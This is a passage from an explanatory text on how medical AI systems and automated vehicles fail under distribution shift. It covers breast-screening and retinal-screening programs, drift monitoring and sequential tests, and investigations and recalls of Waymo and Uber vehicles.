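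The rule also did not account for how many recalls the service could handle. British standards require a recall rate below 9%, and Mia's was still 13%. De Vries and colleagues suggest using Mia alongside human readers, as its maker recommends. A clinic that wanted to use Mia alone would have to set the threshold by the highest recall rate it could accept, then check whether the sensitivity was high enough.

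A new threshold also helped one of the brain-scan models described earlier, and in both cases it took much less work than retraining. But setting a threshold requires labelled cases, which a clinic collects slowly. The maker used 97 cancers to set the threshold for the new software, including 35 that the researchers added because there were so few. At Grampian's rate of about 18,600 screens a year, finding 97 cancers takes almost eight months. De Vries and colleagues say many clinics would also lack the data or the expertise, and they propose a national system for setting thresholds.

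A clinic can notice a tripled recall rate within a month, without waiting for diagnoses, but a proper fix takes much longer. As a stopgap, it could raise the threshold until the recall rate returned to its earlier level. This works if the update changed the scores but not their order and if cancer is as common as before. It is safer to treat each update of the X-ray machine as a new site and test the program on images from the new version before using it. This requires the program's approved conditions of use to list the machine's software version, and someone to tell the people responsible for the program when that version changes.

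### Labels, staff and the next hospital

In all of these studies, the correct answers come partly from the people the model is supposed to help. Mia's sensitivity was measured on cancers that human readers had found. If Mia had flagged a cancer that both readers missed, the woman would have had no biopsy, and the study would have counted the flag as a false alarm unless the cancer appeared later.

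De Vries and colleagues looked separately at 138 such *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds. With the new thresholds, Mia would have recalled 47 of the women, whereas recalling 13% of women at random would have included about 18 of them. This is encouraging, but on review, readers could see no lesion in the earlier mammograms of 17 of the 47, so it isn't clear that a recall would have led to a diagnosis.

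The sepsis labels have a similar weakness. Researchers who apply Sepsis-3 to records count a patient only if doctors ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so they classify a patient whose sepsis everyone overlooked as a non-case and a correct alert for that patient as false. The bias can also favor the model. Doctors in the four-system study saw the revised model's alerts, and if an alert prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, it helped create the label that made it correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the original model.

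How often performance falls at a new hospital is uncertain, because researchers didn't choose these models and hospitals at random. Zech and colleagues found a significant fall in three of five comparisons, and with only 39 cases at Indiana, they could have missed a moderate fall there. The revised Epic model scored above its developer's range of 0.83 to 0.86 at two of four health systems and below it at one, though all four had retrained it. De Vries and colleagues cite a 2022 systematic review of external validations in radiology as further evidence that such problems occur elsewhere. A good result at one hospital is also limited evidence of how a model will perform at the next. Mia's new thresholds come from one region with one model of X-ray machine and a mostly white population. De Vries and colleagues want someone to check them at another site with the same machine and software.

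Old records also can't show what staff would have done with the model's output. Mia's 13% recall rate is calculated as if every woman it flags returns for tests, but in a clinic a reader might overrule it or start to trust it too much. Measuring these effects requires live use, as in GEMINI, a later study of Mia. Similarly, if seven out of eight sepsis alerts are false, some nurses will check all eight and others will stop opening them, but patient records from before the alarm was installed can't show how many will do each.

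## Medical systems in live use: prospective studies and monitoring

In a prospective study, researchers install a model in working clinics and follow new patients. They can observe problems that stored records don't show, such as photographs too dark for the model to read or staff who overrule its predictions. However, they may have to wait years to learn which predictions were wrong.

### Eye screening in Thailand

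Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't find it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose answer could take ten weeks. Google developed a program to give a result in less than ten minutes. An earlier test of such a program, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme, all clear enough to grade.

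In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used Google's program. The program was trained on high-quality scans and rejected any image below a set quality standard. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the program rejected more than a fifth of the images. Clinics also had to upload each image for processing, which was slow at several of them. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

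Patients whose images were refused had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This frustrated nurses who saw no sign of disease in the images, and some spent time retaking or editing them to get them accepted.

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured the program's accuracy on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. As a precaution, regional retina specialists also read every image. A separate panel of specialists supplied the correct answers. For retinopathy that threatened the patient's sight, the results were:

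| | Program | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |

A program can have high measured accuracy and still refuse many images, because researchers usually calculate accuracy only on the images that received a grade. Suppose the program refuses one patient in five and performs as it did in the table on the rest. Then 80% of healthy patients receive a grade and 95.4% of those get the all-clear, so only 76% of healthy patients get a correct result. If refusals count as referrals, specificity is 76%, and sensitivity rises from 91% to 93% because the refused patients who have the disease also see a specialist.

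Human graders also find some photographs ungradable. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* tested two doctors on photographs from a hand-held camera and counted ungradable images as referrals. The doctors' specificity was 70% and 76% without drops to widen patients' pupils, and 89% and 92% with them. A clinic may therefore be able to reduce the number of images a grading program refuses by changing how it takes photographs, without changing the program.

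### What a refused image costs

Most patients with ungradable images do not need treatment. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first screening photographs were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% again had ungradable images. Patients with ungradable first images were also older than other patients, with an average age of 72. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, which covers a screening programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives, gives small pupils and clouded eyes as likely reasons, since both are more common in older people and in those who have had diabetes for longer.

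After a refusal, an elderly patient may therefore spend a day travelling, and a working patient may lose a day's pay, usually to learn that nothing is wrong. But a clinic can't simply send these patients home, because some have the disease.

Refused images also take specialist time that the program was meant to save. Thailand aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or about 2.7 million people. If one in five of them needed a specialist appointment because of a refused image, each of the 200 specialists would see 2,700 extra patients a year, or about 11 every working day.

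Google's researchers changed the procedure during the study. As Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, eye specialists began to review images the system had rejected alongside the patient's records, and referred the patient only if necessary. This saved many patients a journey, but a specialist again had to look at these images.

Of the 7,651 patients in the accuracy study, 31.5% received a referral for eye disease, poor vision or an ungradable image. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, accept the accuracy results but note that the benefits for care remain unproven. For example, an immediate result might make patients more likely to attend a referral, but the study didn't establish this, and there may be no specialist available to see them. A requirement for a screening program should therefore limit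 how many patients' images it rejects as ungradable with the clinic's own cameras and lighting, and how often it is wrong about the rest.

### GEMINI

Mia, the breast-screening program whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the X-ray machines, was later used live in the same Scottish region. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the GEMINI study, which evaluated Mia on 10,889 women screened between February and October 2023.

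Every woman's mammograms went through the usual double reading, and the readers couldn't see Mia's output. If they decided against a recall but Mia's output favoured one, a panel of two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious areas marked. The panel reviewed 1,345 women's mammograms and recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. Routine reading found 106 cancers, so the extra review raised the total by 10.4%, or about one more cancer per 1,000 women.

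The extra check alone would increase the number of readings and recalls. The researchers therefore also simulated a second use, in which Mia replaces the second human reader whenever its result matches the first reader's decision not to recall a woman. The planned workflow combines both uses. The table shows the changes from routine double reading, assuming one senior reader performs each extra check.

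| Use of Mia | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check (live) | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Replacing some second readings (simulated) | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Both | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

The 11 cancers are real, but the combined result is modelled, because nobody ran the combined service. It assumes that the first reader would be just as careful knowing that a second person might never look at the images. The estimated rise in detection is also imprecise because it is based on only 11 cases. A 95% confidence interval for that count is about 5 to 20, which corresponds to a rise of 5% to 19%.

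Three conditions limit what GEMINI can show about distribution shift. First, the clinics paused all changes to the X-ray machines' hardware and software because the earlier study had shown that such changes could affect Mia. GEMINI therefore can't show how well a service would cope with an update.

Second, Mia's maker recommended recalibrating the program before the study, but time and governance constraints prevented this. The researchers instead used thresholds from the earlier data, although the machines now ran software version 1.10 and the earlier study had covered versions 1.7 and 1.8. Mia recommended recalling 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% before. The difference could be due to chance or the newer software, but it is much smaller than the earlier jump.

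Third, about a tenth of the examinations that reached Mia fell outside its intended use, so it didn't read them. If cancer is equally common among those women, the rise in detection across both groups would be about 9.3%. A computer fault had a larger effect, because sessions timed out after 30 minutes of inactivity and Mia never received the images of 4,992 women. If they are included too, the 11 extra cancers amount to a rise of about 6.6%. A hospital can fix a fault like this, but testing the model on stored images would not have revealed it.

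### MASAI

A randomised trial can show whether a program changes what happens to patients. In MASAI, the largest such trial in breast screening, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI system, a different product from Mia, decided whether one or two radiologists should read each examination and marked suspicious areas. Both groups were screened over the same period, so a general change in the population should affect them equally.

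The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes no change and an increase of up to 18%.

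In a mammography trial, screening with AI had a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% without AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

The higher sensitivity may overstate the benefit of AI. Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have appeared at the next screening or later. Others may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm, and finding those would raise the sensitivity without helping the women.

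MASAI is strong evidence about this AI system in Swedish screening, but it doesn't show how a different program would perform elsewhere. The women in MASAI had a median age of 54, compared with 60 in GEMINI. The interval cancer results appeared in January 2026, about three years after the last women joined in December 2022. A hospital that waited for this kind of evidence after every software update would always be judging a version several years old.

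### Monitoring the inputs

A hospital's equipment and patients change over the years it uses a program, so the hospital needs to monitor the program. The quickest method is an input drift test, which compares recent inputs with a reference set from a period when the program worked well. The test doesn't require diagnoses, so a hospital can run it every day.

One common measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) use in *dashi*, a software library for studying shifts in health data. For a reference distribution P and a recent distribution Q, let M be their average, (P + Q)/2. The distance is

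√[½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no values in common. If the share of X-rays from portable machines rises from 10% to 50%, for example, the distance is 0.38. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence itself, it stays finite when a new type of scanner appears that was absent from the reference data, because M includes both sets.

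Images have too many pixels to compare one at a time, so a hospital can check whether a classifier can tell recent images from reference ones, as in importance weighting.

Frequent testing creates false alarms. A hospital that tests 100 variables a day at the usual 5% significance level should expect five alarms a day even if nothing has changed. With enough patients, a test will also detect differences too small to matter.

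Even a large, real shift may do no harm. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tested a program that looks for tumours in tissue images. The reference data came from three hospitals that used the same type of scanner, and two hospitals with other scanners served as new sites. Half of the images from each site showed tumours, so differences in tumour prevalence can't explain the results.

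| | Hospital with Hamamatsu scanner | Hospital with Philips scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by two general distance measures | About 25 times normal variation | About 25 times normal variation |
| Shift by Mahalanobis distance | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in AUC | Fell by about 0.25 | Rose by 0.03 to 0.05 |

"Normal variation" is the average distance between random batches from the reference hospitals and the full reference set. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each image feature usually varies. By this measure, the hospital where the program improved had shifted twice as far as the one where it failed. An alarm based on any of these distances would have sounded at both hospitals.

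The program's confidence was more informative. At the hospital where it failed, its probabilities clustered around 50%, while at the other they remained well separated. Guan and Zhou therefore recommend monitoring confidence alongside the inputs. The evidence for this is thin, because they drew all 20 test batches for each hospital from that hospital's images, so the 40 batches are closer to two observations than forty. A program can also be confidently wrong, like the kidney disease models described earlier, and monitoring its confidence would not detect such errors.

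An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. A sudden fall in recorded lactate results could mean that the hospital has healthier patients, which might require a new threshold, or that the link to the laboratory's computer has broken and needs to be repaired.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how misidentifying the cause of a shift affects performance estimates. They tested a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. When customers had really become less active, importance weighting estimated the model's F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) to within 0.01. When a database fault had replaced half of the activity records with zeros, the estimate was off by 0.16, whereas assuming that performance hadn't changed would have given an error of only 0.09. Importance weighting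 failed because it treated active customers with missing records as inactive. A hospital could make the same mistake with missing test results.

### Delayed labels and the effects of treatment

A hospital needs the correct answers to measure accuracy directly, and these may come late or never. In GEMINI, the panel dismissed Mia's warning for 1,290 women, some of whom may have had a cancer too small to recognise. Counting the interval cancers takes three years of follow-up, which the researchers didn't have when they published, so they couldn't calculate the true sensitivity of either Mia or the readers.

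Acting on a model's output also changes the data. GEMINI's records include the 11 extra cancers only because Mia prompted another look. Otherwise, they would have shown 106 cancers, all found by the human readers. The extra cancers raise the total to 117 and lower the readers' share to 91%, even though the readers found the same 106.

Treatment has a stronger effect because it can prevent the outcome the model predicted. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra care, and an alarm flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat all 200 and prevent half of the 80 deteriorations.

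| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Share of alerts that appear correct | 40% | 20% |

The alarm has prevented 40 deteriorations and predicts as well as before, but both measures have worsened. If the treatment always worked, the measured sensitivity would be zero. A hospital that judged the alarm by these records might switch it off.

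A sepsis alarm can also look more accurate because its alerts prompt clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that count as evidence of sepsis, as with the revised Epic model. Collecting more of the same records won't remove either bias.

Evaluating a model in live use requires patients whose care the model didn't influence. GEMINI hid Mia's opinion during the routine readings until the readers had decided, and MASAI had a control group. In routine use, a hospital could introduce an alarm one ward at a time and compare wards, or withhold a random share of alerts. Withholding alerts is ethical only while doctors are uncertain whether the alerts help. Comparing the number of deaths or deteriorations among all patients, flagged and unflagged, also avoids the problem in the table, where the total fell from 100 to 60.

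### A sequential test for harmful shift

If a hospital can obtain reliable labels for a few recent cases each week, for example by asking a specialist to reread some scans, it can test whether the error rate has risen. But if it ran a separate test at the 5% significance level every week for a year, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing had changed. A sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period of use, however often the hospital checks.

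Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, developed a test that needs few true labels because it also uses labels made by a model. The labelling model can be a larger general-purpose one or even the deployed model itself. For a diagnostic program, the test would work as follows:

1. Before launch, estimate the program's normal error rate and calculate an upper limit U for it that is very likely to be correct. Choose a tolerance, which is the increase in error that the hospital will accept.
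2. Each week, have the labelling model label a large number of recent scans, and have a specialist label a small random sample.
3. Estimate that week's error rate from the model-made labels, then correct it by how far those labels misjudged the error rate in the specialist's sample.
4. Average the weekly estimates since launch and subtract a margin for chance. The result, L, is a lower limit on the true average error. The margin is wide enough for L to be valid in every week at once with a chosen probability.
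5. Raise an alarm if L is greater than U plus the tolerance.

In symbols, the estimate in step 3 is

error = η × A + B − η × C.

A is the error rate on the large set according to the model-made labels. B is the error rate in the specialist's sample according to the specialist, and C is the error rate in the same sample according to the labelling model. The number η sets how much the estimate relies on model-made labels, and the hospital must choose it using only data from previous weeks.

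For example, the labelling model flags the program as wrong on 6% of 2,000 scans. In a sample of 100, the specialist finds 10 errors and the labelling model flags 7 of them. With η = 1, the estimate is 6% + 10% − 7% = 9%. The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the labelling model is poor.

The combined estimate is more precise. The specialist's 100 labels alone would give a standard error of 3 percentage points. In the combined estimate, chance in the specialist's sample matters only for the three scans on which the two sets of labels disagree, so the standard error falls to about 1.8 points. Matching that with specialist labels alone would take nearly three times as many. If the labelling model disagreed with the specialist more often, this advantage would shrink or disappear, and the best η would be near zero.

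Zhang and colleagues prove that if the average error never exceeds the normal rate by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is no higher than a limit chosen in advance, such as 5%. The proof makes no assumption about the type of shift or the quality of the labelling model, but it requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of current ones. Biopsy results from a screening clinic wouldn't qualify, because only recalled women have biopsies. The test also doesn't solve the problem of outcomes that treatment has changed, so it is better suited to scans that a specialist can reread than to forecasts of which patients will deteriorate.

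The guarantee also covers only false alarms, and the test can be slow to detect a real problem because it averages over the whole period since launch. If the error rate is 5% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 15%, the average takes another 13 weeks to exceed 7%. With a tolerance of two points, the alarm would normally sound even later because the test also allows a margin for chance. A hospital could restart the average at intervals, but it would then have to divide its permitted false-alarm probability among the restarts. The experiments covered image classification, language models and telecommunications, so they do not establish how well the test works in a hospital.

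### Sepsis alerts during Covid-19

Alert counts are available immediately and require no labels. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from Epic's original sepsis model at hospitals in four health systems as the pandemic began. It used the same threshold at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first Covid-19 case | Three weeks after |
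|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations and so had fewer of their healthier patients, but this can explain only part of the increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be 14%. The rest of the increase, to 21%, must have another cause, such as patients with Covid-19 whose fever and abnormal test results raised their scores. Two weeks later the hospitals had 1,504 alerts a day, with still far fewer patients than before the pandemic.

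The University of Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with Covid-19, as the number of Covid-19 patients was rising. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the alerts' accuracy, but a hospital could have estimated it roughly within days by reviewing a random sample of 100 alerts. Even accurate alerts may be of little use if they prompt treatment for bacterial sepsis in patients with a viral infection.

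Karandeep Singh, one of the study's researchers, said in a University of Michigan statement that even well-resourced hospitals have a limited capacity to respond. A monitoring plan therefore needs a limit on the number of alerts and should name a person with the authority to raise the threshold or switch the model off.

### How many hospitals monitor their models

Most American hospitals that use predictive models report some evaluation or monitoring. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey from 2024, in which 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records. Of those, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, and 58% did so for all or most. Another 18% didn't know, which is a concern because the survey went to the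 person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

These figures probably overstate how many hospitals would notice a harmful shift. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and although Chang and colleagues adjusted for differences in size and location, hospitals with better oversight may have been more willing to answer. Hospitals also reported only whether they evaluated or monitored their models, not how, so one that counts alerts once a year and one that has specialists check a random sample every week could both have answered yes.

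Hospitals with fewer resources appear to check their models less. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report testing models locally for accuracy and bias. They also have more trouble finding enough labelled cases. A hospital with 20 sepsis cases a month would need more than a year to collect 264, the number the Scottish team needed to measure Mia's sensitivity.

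## Accident investigations and recalls of automated vehicles

A failure by an automated car is usually easier to recognise than a wrong prediction by a hospital's model, which the hospital may never discover. Investigators can often reconstruct the car's failure to a fraction of a second from video and software logs. Two federal agencies conduct most of these investigations in the United States. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents, determines a probable cause and recommends changes, but can't order them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can order a manufacturer to recall those with a safety defect.

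Investigators can establish what the sensors detected in a single failure, how the software interpreted it and what the car did next. Estimating how often the failure happens requires fleet statistics, because investigators start from cases that went wrong and don't see the encounters that went well. Investigations also rarely show whether missing training data caused the failure. To show that, someone would have to add the missing examples, retrain the model and check whether it now handles the same scene, and usually only the manufacturer can do this.

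Three kinds of cause are worth separating, because each calls for a different remedy.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The situation was rare in the training data | Few similar examples in the data, and better behaviour after retraining with more |
| A wrong rule or design choice | The system detected the hazard but responded badly, or its designers left the case out |
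| A missing fallback | Nobody, and no second system, was ready to act when the main system failed |

One failure can have all three.

### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash is still one of the most detailed public accounts of a driving software failure.

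The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph and was roughly 110 metres away, with ample room to stop. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and 2.6 seconds before impact briefly classified her as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing.

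The changing labels mattered because the software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and discarded those positions whenever the label changed. Without that history, a person walking steadily across the road looks stationary, so the software kept predicting that Herzberg would stand still or move along the next lane. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

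Even then the car didn't brake, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to prevent violent braking for false alarms. If the car had braked immediately at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph rather than about 39.

Neither fallback prevented the crash, because Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test software was driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

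The findings support two of the three causes: bad design choices and a missing fallback. People pushing bicycles may also have been rare in Uber's training data, which could explain why the system kept changing its label for Herzberg. But a system that kept a record of her earlier positions could have predicted that she would cross the car's path, even without classifying her correctly.

### Waymo and school buses

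In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car without a safety driver approached a stopped school bus from a side street and halted, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side while students were getting off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). All 50 states require drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that has stopped on an undivided two-lane road (Education Week, 2026). The bus signals drivers to stop with flashing red lights and a stop sign on a hinged arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

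Waymo's engineers identified a cause the same month. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software includes features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After the change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on to clear the path.

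The features existed before the release but caused this behaviour only after it. This is a distribution shift inside the software. The buses and streets stayed the same, but the part of the system that chooses manoeuvres began to receive different predictions from another part. Mia's recall rate tripled for a similar reason after an update to the X-ray machines that supplied its images. In both cases, testing the unchanged component on its old inputs would not have revealed a problem.

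The rarity of school bus encounters is a poor explanation, since Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a local news station in January 2026 that the cars handled thousands of them a week. Waymo's first known case came on 22 September, within about a week of the release reaching most of the fleet. The recall report instead supports the explanation that the software followed a wrong rule, which gave clearing the way priority over staying stopped. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety engineer Koopman objects that a bus won't move until it has closed its door and switched off its signals, so the car had no reason to move.

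### How a software recall works

Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a correction, installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, and filed the recall on 10 December. According to the filing, all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect. A software fault is present in every car that runs the same version, whereas a bad batch of brake parts may affect only some of the cars in a recall. The company can also replace faulty software across the fleet within days, without anyone visiting a garage.

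Waymo's recall filing formally recorded a defect that the company believed it had already fixed. Waymo refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The filing is still useful because it commits the company to a description of the defect and a completion date, which regulators can compare with later incidents.

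At first it was unclear whether the fix had failed. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin's school district complained on 20 November of five more violations since 5 November, when Waymo wrote that its updates were in place. But the rollout had only begun on 5 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, the last on 14 November.

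### A wrong answer from a remote worker

A slow rollout can't explain an incident on 12 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus loading students on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop.

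The car then sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt.

This failure looks different from the one in the recall. The car correctly stopped and deferred to a human, as engineers want an uncertain system to do, but the human was wrong. The preliminary facts therefore suggest a weak fallback. The design is also open to question, because a single mistaken answer was enough to send the car past a bus. Waiting another minute would have done very little harm compared with hitting a child, so even a small chance that the signals were active justified waiting. Waymo could have required the car to wait until it no longer detected the stop arm, or until a second person agreed with the first.

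The NTSB hasn't said why the car requested confirmation or what the worker could see on the screen. The software may have had trouble interpreting an unusual view of the bus, or Waymo may have required confirmation as a routine step. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

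One Waymo and five ordinary passenger cars passed the school bus that morning in Austin. Peña has said that Waymo is confident its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do, but one morning is too little evidence to settle that. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). With that number and a complete count of violations, the agency could calculate a violation rate and compare it with a rate for human drivers.

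### The November 2026 query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the defect. Most of the school bus incidents identified in the agency's first investigation occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the correction. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools documented six, according to the same article. In one of the Austin cases, the car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street.

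Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has "received no citations since March".

Incidents continued after the fix, so it didn't end the problem, but it may have made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, whereas the later incidents could have accumulated over a much longer period. If NHTSA had found eight incidents from those two months and 12 from the next ten, 60% would have come after the fix, even though the monthly number had fallen from 4 to 1.2. Reports may also have become more complete once school districts started looking for Waymo cars in their video. The public can't calculate the actual rates because NHTSA is keeping the incident totals confidential.

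Waymo's reply is hard to assess for similar reasons. A violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and issues a ticket, so the number of citations is a lower limit on the number of violations. Schools are also closed for much of the summer. The NTSB was already investigating another Austin case, from 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). Still, if the claim is accurate, several months of term time without a citation would be an improvement on the autumn of 2025, when Waymo received 12 in seven weeks.

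The later incidents may not share a cause with the earlier ones. In the January case, the car moved because of a remote worker's answer, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that it was trying to get out of the bus's way. NHTSA says its query is partly meant to find out what caused the incidents after the fix. So far, the evidence supports attributing the original defect to a wrong rule and at least one later incident to a failed fallback, but it doesn't support any general explanation of the rest.

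### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it. Nobody was hurt, according to The Next Web (2026), but a car can lose control in deep water.

The car detected the floodwater but responded wrongly, because on faster roads the software might slow for such water without stopping. Waymo doesn't explain why. Slowing may have been a compromise, since stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind. Or the software may have been trained on too few floods, which are much rarer than school buses, to judge the depth of the water. The recall report supports a wrong response more directly than a lack of data, but it doesn't rule out that a lack of data contributed to the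 wrong response. A learned model in the Fail2Drive simulations failed similarly when it detected a vehicle in its path and planned to continue at full speed.

The recall covers 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022. Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, so a faulty response to an uncommon situation can remain in the software despite extensive driving. The school bus fault appeared within days because the cars often encountered school buses.

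On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. This first remedy didn't change how the cars respond to water, and Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May. Narrowing the operational design domain is a reasonable fallback because it can take effect within hours. But it depends on forecasts and maps, so it can miss floods that weather forecasts don't predict, such as those from a burst water main.

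### Traffic lights without power

The remote workers who serve as a fallback for automated vehicles can be overwhelmed. On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. So many cars sent requests at once that the responses were delayed. The company suspended its service during the outage.

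A single dark traffic light is an ordinary event, and Waymo's software had a rule for it. The power cut darkened hundreds at once. This was a shift in how often the situation occurred, and the cars sent more requests for help to remote staff. By Waymo's account, the weak point was the capacity of that staff. A radiologist has the same problem when a new scanner sends 60 scans for review instead of 10. Measuring how often cars ask for help on normal days won't reveal the problem, because a power cut makes many cars ask at once.

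### Freeway construction zones

A company's recall report does not always identify the cause of the problem. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), for example, covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane.

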